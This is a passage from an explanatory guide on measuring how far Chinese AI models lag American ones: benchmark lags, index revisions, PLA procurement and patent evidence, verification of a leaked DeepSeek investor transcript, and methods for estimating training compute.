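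A larger gap in points can even go with a shorter lag. On the June version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores on a scale from 0 to 100, V4 Pro was 11 points below GPT-5.5, while GLM-5.2 was 9 points below Claude Fable 5, the leader when GLM-5.2 came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that a closed model had first reached V4 Pro's score 2.2 months earlier and GLM-5.2's score 3.4 months earlier. This can happen because the gap in points is measured against the best current rival, while the lag depends on how quickly the frontier rose in the past.

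Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) estimates the lag by comparing the best open-weight model available on each day of the period with the frontier's past scores. It also reports an average gap of 8 points, which it compares with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so converting points to months at OpenAI's pace would give a lag about twice as long as Epoch's four months.

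Averaging the lag over every day also gives a longer lag than measuring it only on release days. After a release, the lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, which is why Raschka gives two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Two models rarely have the same score, so analysts also need a rule for matching them. On the ECI, scaling01 placed Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models that were 5.3 and 4.4 months older. Fitting smooth trend lines to the two countries' best models gave a lag of 6.1 months. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch's table from May, OpenAI reached the lower end of that range in December 2025 and the upper end in April 2026. Given the measurement error in K3's score alone, the lag could be anywhere from under three months to about seven.

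All these figures are backward-looking. A forward-looking lag, the time until China matches today's best American model, requires a forecast. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and predicted that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. The forecast relies on an ECI score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 had to estimate from Anthropic's own version of the index. Defenders need the forward-looking figure, however uncertain, to judge how long a capability will remain exclusive to American models.

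### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum, which makes unequal models look alike. In CAISI's July table, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96.4% on the PUMaC mathematics problems. The two models came out at about the same time, so the lag on this test was roughly zero, even though V4 Pro was far behind on the unpublished PortBench. When scores bunch near the maximum, a one-point error can also move the matching date by months in either direction.

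An average can hide large gaps on the harder tests. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the three best open-weight models are six to eight points behind GPT-5.5 overall, but they solved only 4% to 12% of research-level physics problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 27%. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, objects to averaging across tests partly because readers can miss a single result that is very different.

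### One set of scores, two lags

Every overall score gives some tests more weight than others, and changing the weights can shift the estimated lag of a model with uneven skills by months. In the example below, the Chinese model has V4 Pro's rounded scores on a mathematics test (96) and PortBench (44), and the American models are invented.

| Model | Release | Mathematics | Programming | Score with 75% mathematics, 25% programming | Score with 25% mathematics, 75% programming |
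|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American model A | 8 months earlier | 84 | 48 | 75 | 57 |
| American model B | 2 months earlier | 92 | 56 | 83 | 65 |
| Chinese model | today | 96 | 44 | 83 | 57 |

If mathematics counts for 75%, the Chinese model scores 0.75 × 96 + 0.25 × 44 = 83, the same as model B, so the lag is two months. If programming counts for 75%, the Chinese model scores 57, the same as model A, so the lag is eight months. Both calculations are correct, and the right weights depend on what the reader wants to do with the models.

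CAISI weights its domains equally, whereas the June version of the Intelligence Index, described in Artificial Analysis (2026), gave half its weight to three tests of agent work. The index also included no hacking challenges or abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro had done badly in CAISI's tests. Unsurprisingly, V4 Pro's lag was much shorter on the index than in CAISI's evaluation.

Developers have even more freedom when they choose what to report. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. When K3 was announced, its lag was about a month and a half on the Intelligence Index and about five months on the ECI. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested three to five months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and thought the minimum was four. He added that "the months are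 denser now", meaning that the same lag covers more progress than it used to.

The ECI's statistical method reduces the need to pick weights by hand, but someone still has to choose which benchmarks to include. An index built from ten programming tests and one biology test will mostly measure programming.

### When the index itself changes

Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them, which keeps its index informative but breaks comparisons over time. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out. In June, version 4.1 replaced three tests with harder ones, dropped a saturated one and changed the weights:

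| Model | Version 4.0, April | Version 4.1, June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 |

The models were the same, yet Kimi K2.6's distance from GPT-5.5 doubled from 6 points to 12, and V4 Pro overtook it.

More revisions followed in the autumn. The current version, set out in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Its *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 on this version. Someone who compared that with the 54 K2.6 scored on an earlier version in April would conclude that Moonshot's models had become worse.

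Raschka (2026) warns against mixing versions for this reason. He calculated the lag from the Progress Index because he could hold its first version fixed. That index also applies item response theory to the company's tests. His figures can therefore be compared with one another, but not with a lag that someone else computed from the Intelligence Index.

### Which models and which dates

Many of the estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, and readers then treat the result as China's lag behind the United States. This made little difference in 2026, because the ten best open-weight models on the Intelligence Index in April all came from developers based in China, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below the open Kimi K2.6 on the ECI.

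Substituting the open-weight lag for China's lag works less well for trends. Raschka's list of leading open-weight models includes the American models Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, which was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Ergo from Amazon, which was 175 days behind. A chart of the open-weight lag that goes back to 2024 therefore partly reflects Meta's performance. It would also omit any Chinese model that its developer kept closed or used only internally.

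The choice of date matters as much. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The company announced the model on April 7 but didn't release its first public model of that class, Claude Fable 5, until June. If a Chinese model matched this level of ability, analysts who counted from February would report a lag about three and a half months longer than those who counted from June. Even the February date is somewhat uncertain, because the version employees first used may have differed from the one Anthropic announced.

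Using internal dates for American models alone would be unfair, since Chinese developers also finish models before they release them. Outsiders seldom know when developers in either country finished a model. Scaling01 guesses that American companies spend longer on safety testing and that this could add about a month to the real lag, but offers no data. For open-weight models, analysts must also choose whether to count from the announcement or from the publication of the weights. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights at the end of the month. Raschka counts from when the weights are published.

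More testing can't settle any of these choices. Someone forecasting what Chinese companies will build next should prefer internal dates, if they can be found, while someone worried about misuse should count from the day anyone can download the weights.

### Disagreements about facts

In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3's hacking skills were six to seven months behind, while CAISI had estimated only about four months in September. The estimates may differ because the two organizations use different rules for matching dates, but probably also because they used different tests and got different results. AISI also got two estimates for GLM-5.2, four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on a simulated network. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

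Sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's May chart, which shows the gap between the two countries widening, with the Intelligence Index, which shows it staying roughly constant. CAISI's text is more cautious than that reading of the chart, stating only that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months.

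China's lag could hold steady in months while the gap in points grows. For example, if the frontier gains 10 points a month in one period and 20 a month in the next, a follower that reaches each score six months later stays six months behind, but the gap grows from 60 points to 120.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of index also give different lags in months. When scaling01 fitted trend lines to both, Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but never to catch up on the ECI. The choice of tests is a more likely cause than the Intelligence Index's upper limit of 100, which could make the leaders' progress look slower. Scaling01 corrected for that limit and still found faster progress at Moonshot and Z.ai.

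The reasons to trust CAISI's result are that it used unpublished tests and committed to a set of benchmarks in advance. The Decoder favors Artificial Analysis on the grounds that the company is independent, whereas CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". Artificial Analysis's tests are also closer to everyday work.

Evidence from outside both organizations partly supports CAISI. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on private tests but four to six months behind on public ones. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would private tests that are harder or that cover skills the open-weight models' developers neglected. Artificial Analysis has also moved toward private tests, which it said in September was "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A later revision raised the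 private tests' share of its index from 40% to 45%.

The evidence that the lag is growing is weaker. Epoch's average rose from three months in its 2025 estimate to four in 2026, a change too small to mean much given the error in the scores. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven, but cautioned that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six, but the tests also changed. Running the May tests unchanged on Kimi K3.1 Pro would give a much better indication of the trend.

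## Reading papers, procurement notices, job postings and company filings

Tests and rankings cover only models that someone has released. Analysts turn to documents to find out how a developer built a model, which customers want it, or what the developer plans next. Almost every document has an author with something to gain. Researchers want credit, an army wants companies to bid for its contracts, an employer wants applicants, and a listed company wants investors but also has to avoid legal trouble. Knowing the motive helps an analyst decide which parts of a document to believe.

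### Research papers and patents

In a paper, researchers give their names and employers, describe their methods and often report what hardware they used. DeepSeek's much-quoted figure for its training cost comes from such a paper.

Technical details can also reveal something that a developer left out. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic AI chips, each with less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, used the memory comparison to narrow down the type of chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes and its 950 series at least 112, which leaves the older Ascend 910B, with 64, or a similar chip from another Chinese company. The argument depends on Meituan's account being true. The account is more believable because Meituan also called the shortage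 of memory its main bottleneck, which a company inventing a success story would have little reason to add.

Papers from military institutes show what their researchers have tried. In June 2024, staff of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described how they had adapted Meta's Llama 13B, an open-weight model, for open-source intelligence. They also wrote that current language models made up too much for direct use in such work. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, cites the paper as evidence of interest, but the paper doesn't show that any unit uses the model.

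Patents need even more caution, because an inventor can patent a system without putting it into service. In October 2024 a research institute of the state-owned arms maker NORINCO applied for a patent on a military language model trained on sources ranging from news reports to agents' reports and intercepted signals. According to the application, the model would support every step of intelligence work. That claim is less informative than the engineers' choice to build on ChatGLM, an open model from Tsinghua University and Z.ai. Even such clues can be ambiguous. OpenAI's logo appears repeatedly in the diagrams of another military patent application, but Haver couldn't tell whether the inventors had used any of OpenAI's tools.

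Officers and engineers also publish opinions. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, and many of the writers worried that their military was behind the American one. Such articles are more candid than official speeches, although writers who want a bigger budget have a reason to stress a lag.

Large numbers of papers can support a judgment about intentions. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 for work that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. Most dealt with routine applications, but CSET found enough others to conclude that China's stated aim of building AGI was genuine. Paper counts are much weaker evidence of how close anyone is to building AGI.

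### What the Chinese army asks for

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is the largest published study of requests for military AI in China. It covers more than 9,000 requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued to potential suppliers in 2023 and 2024.

From a larger set of procurement documents, the researchers picked out the AI-related ones using a list of keywords and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The same model translated the documents into English and extracted the main details of each project. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, looking for requests about command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and checked the translations against the Chinese text. They set aside most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later reports.

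The researchers' definition of "AI-related" is broad. A purchase qualifies if it "may involve" AI systems, if it includes hardware that could run them, or if it is for collecting, processing or labeling data. They also kept many doubtful cases, such as network security software that might not use AI. So not all 9,000 requests are for AI systems, and only some concern language models.

The requests are often specific. One was for a way to control more than 80 airborne systems at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a system to make deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), with a searchable library of samples from sources in at least ten languages. A third called for storage for five million faces and five million vehicles. Many requests dealt with detecting ships and submarines, where the United States has an advantage. Some were for chips designed by Nvidia or AMD,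 or for DeepSeek's models.

A procurement request is evidence that a buyer wants something, which suggests that the buyer doesn't yet have it or doesn't have enough of it. Probasco and colleagues don't know which projects produced anything that worked. Most had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, so the researchers interpret them as experiments. They also chose not to count requests by technique or military task, because many were too vague to classify. Their finding that the PLA was especially interested in the sea is therefore an impression from extensive reading and can't be expressed as a percentage.

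CSET has since drawn on these documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). Requests for Nvidia chips show that the PLA wants them. How much a ban would hurt the PLA depends on what it could buy instead, which the requests don't show.

Award notices also name the supplier and usually the price. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) analyzed 2,857 of them from the same two years. They classified each notice twice, once by keywords in its title and once with GPT-4.1 mini, and a person decided whenever the results disagreed. The second classification was necessary because the keywords included common words such as "data", "software" and "server".

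State-owned companies and research institutes with defense ties made up 11 of the top 15 suppliers. But almost three-quarters of the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is drawing on the civilian economy.

Selection could explain part of that result. The PLA publishes requests largely to reach companies that haven't worked for it before, and it keeps secret projects out of the public record. Companies that do well can later win contracts by invitation, which aren't published either. Private newcomers are therefore probably overrepresented among published contracts. These contracts also tend to be small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, and Probasco's team found no major weapons system among the requests.

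Trends are also hard to establish. McFaul and colleagues were missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so they compared only May to December of each year. They report growth of 16%, but their counts rose from 1,039 to 1,249 awards, or 20%. Both figures measure growth in published notices, and the PLA could have published more without buying more.

Translation also introduces errors. The Chinese word *mubiao* can mean a military target or just an object, so "target detection" may only mean finding objects in a picture. Probasco and colleagues warn that some of the requests they list under space targeting may be about surveillance instead. Chinese buyers use "large model" for many kinds of AI, including some that aren't generative, so Haver counted a "large model" as generative only when something else in the document confirmed it.

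### How much of it is for intelligence work

Haver asked a narrower question than CSET did, which was whether the PLA was using generative AI for intelligence work. She compared military newspapers, journal articles, patents, procurement records and contractors' websites, mostly from 2023 onward. The procurement records contained hundreds of likely references to generative AI, but only three likely showed a purchase or attempted purchase for intelligence work. Another 15 were plausible but too vague to confirm.

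One of the three was a November 2024 tender for a system to search online data for "early signs and related signals" of disease outbreaks. Probasco's team quotes a request with the same wording, so the two studies almost certainly describe the same document, and citing both would count one piece of evidence twice. Haver also found that a Beijing company, Zhongke Wenge, came first in the bidding. That is better evidence than the tender alone, but it doesn't show that the system works.

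The two studies are less consistent on DeepSeek. By late May 2025, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defense-industry procurement documents, including repeated references to the same documents, the earliest of which dated from February 2025. CSET's collection ends in December 2024, yet Probasco's team writes that it includes requests for DeepSeek's models. Either Haver's collection missed some documents or CSET's runs past its stated end date, so neither study is a reliable basis for dating the PLA's first interest in DeepSeek.

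None of those procurement records shows whether the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence. Haver judges that it likely does, based on a contractor's claim, but she warns that companies selling such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work. DataExa, for example, advertises what it calls China's first military large model and claims the model serves over 70 military uses, from commanding troops to coordinating drone swarms. The company's promotional video was more useful, because the screens showed that the intelligence chatbot was running on ChatGLM.

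### Company filings and job postings

The contractor behind the DeepSeek claim, TRS, is listed on a Chinese stock exchange and must publish annual reports. Directors can face penalties for false accounts, so a figure in an annual report deserves more trust than the same figure on a website. According to Haver, TRS reported that its open-source intelligence business earned 25 million yuan ($3.4 million) in 2024 and gained 90 new defense customers. Even if all of that revenue came from the new customers, they paid an average of only about 280,000 yuan ($38,000) each. The PLA was buying from TRS, but apparently in small amounts.

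The legal risk doesn't make every statement in a filing equally reliable. An auditor can check revenue against invoices, but could not determine whether switching to a DeepSeek model had greatly increased the "practical effectiveness" of TRS's own model, as the company claimed. TRS's statement that customers for its intelligence model include the PLA's National Defense University falls between the two, because it is specific enough to be clearly true or false but hard for outsiders to check.

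Z.ai, one of the developers of China's leading models, has had to publish accounts since it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Accounts show how much a developer earns, how much it spends on research, and whether it could afford a much larger training run. They don't usually separate the cost of training one model from the cost of failed experiments, salaries and data, so an analyst still has to guess what share of the spending went to training that model.

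Job postings, such as those in Epoch AI's archive, give an earlier but weaker signal. If a developer suddenly advertised many jobs for chip designers, that would suggest it planned to make its own chips. But it may never fill the jobs, or may only be replacing people who left. A building permit shows more commitment, since it names a site and costs money.

Job postings can also show which parent organization an institute belongs to. Haver cited a graduate recruitment notice on a government website to establish that the institute behind the intelligence patent belonged to NORINCO. Incidental facts like this are often the most reliable in a document, because nobody had much reason to distort them.

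### An early attempt at standing indicators

Most of these studies use documents that are months or years old. CSET's *China’s Advanced AI Research* describes a 2022 pilot "watchboard" meant to flag new evidence of Chinese progress toward AGI as it appeared. The watchboard was modeled on the lists of warning signs that intelligence agencies keep for weapons programs.

The researchers built a database of Chinese scientists and institutes and their connections. They then drew up a list of search terms in Chinese and English, including the names of selected scientists, and expected to keep it to between 100 and 200 terms. Software periodically searched for these terms in the database, in a large collection of scholarly papers, and on news and other websites, and passed the matches to an analyst. Deciding what should count as a warning sign was difficult because there was no agreed path to AGI,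 whereas experts on weapons programs know roughly which steps lead to a bomb. The pilot therefore tracked who was doing what and did not try to measure progress in numbers.

CSET reported one success and one failure. The success involved Xiamen University. An international survey had dropped the university's AGI program from its list, but searches in 2021 found a new AI institute there, professors who wrote about AGI, and 93 papers written jointly with the technology company Tencent. The success was modest, since the researchers acknowledged that they had found only signs that the university was moving back toward AGI, not a "hot" program.

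The researchers failed to notice until late that a large AI research complex had grown up in Wuhan. By their own count of papers in Chinese journals, one school at Wuhan University had ranked first in the country for AI in 2015 and second in 2020. This information was available, but nobody had set up a search to bring it to an analyst's attention.

Other analysts have proposed different signs. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* recommends following research investment, applications and patents. An article listed in the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot China's AI Ambitions* argues that people might have predicted DeepSeek's success from factors such as government recognition and closeness to leading national research institutions. Jamestown published this in February 2025, after DeepSeek had succeeded. The factors would be worth watching only if few companies with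 them had failed, and an account that starts from a company known to have succeeded can't show that.

### Sources that close

A system of standing indicators depends on continued access to its sources. CSET's watchboard relied heavily on CNKI, China's main academic database. In March 2023 CNKI told foreign universities that from April 1 it would suspend their access to dissertations, conference proceedings and some official statistics. Journal articles remained available, but dissertations often contain more detail about methods and equipment.

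The procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 were also "no longer accessible online" when Probasco and colleagues wrote about them in February 2026. They don't say who removed the documents or when. The removal may have been deliberate, or the sites may delete old tenders routinely. Because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, Probasco and colleagues quote them without citing any, and ask readers with questions to get in touch. Haver's procurement records are also in a private archive, but for most websites she links to copies saved by the Internet Archive.

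An outsider who doubts a quotation from these tenders therefore has to trust the people who saved copies. Analysts can reduce the problem by archiving each page on the day they find it, but this doesn't help with documents that nobody saved.

### Checking the DeepSeek transcript

On July 23, 2026, a document appeared on the Chinese internet that was presented as a record of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answering investors' questions for almost four hours. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the meeting to May. Liang rarely gives interviews, so analysts were eager to use the document, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* drew on the leaked minutes to explain what he wants. Their value as evidence depends on whether they are genuine.

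Nobody has publicly traced the transcript to the meeting. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified it and that DeepSeek had not immediately answered questions about it. The meeting itself almost certainly took place. On May 22, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put AGI research ahead of commercial products. In June the South China Morning Post described an online meeting in May, and *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) mentioned a "four-hour meeting" that people in the industry were already discussing. These three reports support the transcript only weakly, because they came out before the leak and a forger could have read them.

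DeepSeek's reaction is better evidence. Fan and Li reported, citing anonymous sources, that the company had suspended a second fundraising round of at least 10 billion yuan, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. Forged comments might also have angered him, but denying them would have been easier than delaying the deal.

Readers of English also have to rely on incomplete translations. Despite its title, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) contains only 13 selected questions and answers. In one, an investor asks about a coding agent catching up to the "MILES/office level". Liang replies that the "office" target is fairly certain but that he wouldn't yet say the same of "MIS". The translators explain Miles as the name of DeepSeek's training software, which makes no sense as a level to catch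 up to. The investor probably said "Mythos" and "Opus", the names of two classes of Anthropic models. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, a month before the meeting.

If that reading is right, Liang was fairly confident of matching Opus at coding but not of matching Mythos. This would be one of the transcript's most useful statements about capability, but readers of the translation would miss it. The mistake is also mild evidence that the text is genuine, since speech-recognition software often gets unfamiliar names wrong, while someone inventing a conversation would have little reason to include such an error.

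The next step is to see whether the technical claims are physically possible. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham compared Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, which Liang mentioned, with Nvidia's GB300 and got a different ratio for each kind of work:

| Measure | Ascend chips needed to match one Nvidia chip |
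|---|---|
| Memory capacity and speed | about 2 |
| Raw computation, or answering users | 3–5 |
| Training a frontier model | 8–10 |

Liang's ratio of four to one is reasonable for a company that plans to use the chips to answer users. For training, the same 16,000 chips would be equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips.

The number of chips also fits DeepSeek's estimated traffic. Cunningham estimates that the chips could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with the large V4 Pro model, or 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash. He estimates demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding the free chatbot, based on DeepSeek's estimated revenue and published prices. So the chips could handle most or all of the paid traffic. This doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei hardware. News reports that it used Huawei chips for part of the "training" don't show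 this either, because the word covers both the long initial run and much lighter work afterward.

*DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes a "6x pricing rule" in Liang's remarks. This is consistent with the theoretical profit margin of 545% over cost that DeepSeek published in March 2025, which means revenue of 6.45 times cost.

A well-informed forger could have made these numbers match, because the chip specifications and the 545% margin were public. The matches are therefore limited evidence that the transcript is genuine, though a mismatch would have been a strong reason to reject it. A detail that was secret in July and confirmed later would be much stronger evidence. DeepSeek was preparing to sell shares to the public when the transcript leaked, and a prospectus would contain audited figures to compare with what Liang tells investors in the transcript.

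Even if the transcript is genuine, it records only what Liang chose to tell investors while he was raising money from them. According to Chinese media cited by Fan and Li, he admitted that DeepSeek relied on Nvidia chips and that China still lagged behind the United States. The admission is more believable because founders don't usually volunteer weaknesses to investors, but a chip shortage is also a good reason to ask for more funding.

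The choice of excerpts also affects the conclusion. Trivium China concluded from the transcript that only computing power was holding back China's best developers. But The Low Down printed an answer in which Liang said the gap in post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training, came mainly from a lack of high-quality labeled data. He said more money or chips would not close that gap faster, and he expected Chinese developers to have largely solved the problem within a year.

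## Estimating how much computing power trained a model

If DeepSeek has 16,000 Huawei chips, as the leaked transcript suggests, that matters mainly because hardware limits what the company can train next. Analysts use training compute to estimate what a cluster could train in three months, or how much hardware a finished model must have needed.

Governments use training compute to decide which models to regulate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two such rules. The EU's AI Act imposes requirements on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule since withdrawn, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use these thresholds only to select models for closer examination, and that tests and risk assessments should then inform the choice of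 safety measures.

Epoch AI's model database goes back to 1950. When a paper doesn't report training compute, Epoch AI estimates it and records its confidence in the estimate, according to *Estimation*, its guide to the database. One of the two basic calculations uses the size of the model and its training data, and the other uses the hardware.

### From parameters and tokens

A language model works mostly by multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding up the products. For each token the model reads, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. In training, the software then works backward through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error in the prediction. This takes another two multiplications and two additions per parameter, half of them to pass the error back to the previous layer and half to calculate the change to the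 parameter itself. That adds 4 FLOP, so the total is 6 per parameter per token:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a well-documented example. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

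6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that compare tokens with one another, which make up a larger share of the computation as texts get longer. For a model trained mainly on short texts, the resulting error is small compared with the uncertainty in estimates for models whose size is unpublished.

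### From chips and time

The other calculation needs no information about the model:

operations = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50%.

DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations in 2.788 million hours, or 10^10 seconds. The estimate from parameters and tokens was 3.3 × 10^24, so utilization was about 33%. It is slightly fairer to count only the 2.664 million hours of pretraining, the initial run on the 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 35%.

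Both results are plausible, so the reported hours fit the reported model. The check would have exposed a gross understatement. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Even at the full 8-bit speed, the run would have needed about 460,000 chip-hours, so a smaller figure would have been physically impossible. The check can't rule out that DeepSeek used somewhat more hours than it reported, because the calculated utilization would still look normal.

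Low-precision arithmetic can also mislead analysts who estimate computing power from the hardware. An analyst who knew only the chip-hours, and assumed the chips ran at 40% of their 8-bit peak speed, would estimate 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is 2.4 times the estimate based on parameters and tokens.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek estimated a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million of this, training on longer texts for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000.

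The $5.6 million is thus the rental value of one successful run. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. Nor does the figure cover the training of one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, whose outputs V3 learned from during post-training.

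DeepSeek stated the exclusions directly after the figure, but people who repeat the figure tend to omit them. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares "$5–6M" for DeepSeek with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o and calls DeepSeek cost-efficient. The comparison is valid only if both figures cover the same costs. The paper also attributes the cost to V3-0324, a March 2025 update, although DeepSeek calculated it for the version released in December 2024.

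The $5.6 million figure remains a useful estimate of what it would cost someone who already had DeepSeek's methods and data to repeat the run on rented chips. To judge what a competitor would need to develop such a model from scratch, an analyst also has to include the experiments, which can cost far more than the final run.

### When the developer discloses nothing

Leaks sometimes provide the inputs for an estimate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analyzed by SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100's 16-bit peak is 312 trillion FLOP per second. At 30% to 40% utilization, training would have taken between 1.8 × 10^25 and 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The range is narrow, but it doesn't account for the chance that the leak is wrong.

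Without a leak, analysts can start by estimating the model's active parameters from the price of using it. Suppose a developer charges $1 per million tokens and half of this is profit. The other 50 cents pays for 900 seconds on a chip that costs $2 an hour. An H100 or H800 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs 3.6 × 10^17 operations in that time, or 3.6 × 10^11 per token. Reading or writing a token takes 2 operations per active parameter, so the model would have about 180 billion active parameters. If three-quarters of the price were profit, the estimate would fall to 90 billion.

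The analyst still doesn't know how many tokens the developer trained the model on. Analysts commonly assume that the developer chose the number of tokens per parameter that gives the best model for a given amount of compute. Training compute is then 6 × (tokens per parameter) × (active parameters)². Because the number of active parameters is squared, halving the estimate of it cuts the compute estimate to a quarter.

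Analysts can check an estimate of a model's size against its output speed, because the chips have to read the active parameters from memory to write a token. If a server can read 25 terabytes a second and writes 100 tokens a second for one user, it reads at most 250 gigabytes per token, enough for 250 billion parameters of 8 bits each. A fast model may be larger than this suggests, because developers can get around the limit, for example by having the model draft several tokens and check them in a single pass. DeepSeek trained V3 in a way that makes this possible.

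Inferring compute from a model's quality, or from the trend of its predecessors, can produce badly wrong estimates. According to Transformer, each GPT model before GPT-4.5 was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, although the better model, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's limited supply of chips also made a run of 10^27 operations unlikely. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that such a run would take at least 200,000 chips, while OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them for its users and experiments.

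A company's total spending gives only a loose upper limit on the computing power used to train a model. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the cost per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million, less than 2% of that sum.

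### Anthropic's correction

Outsiders rarely learn how accurate their estimates of training compute were, but Anthropic gave them an indication in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on how well the company's models had learned to predict text. The same day, his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, and many used far less.

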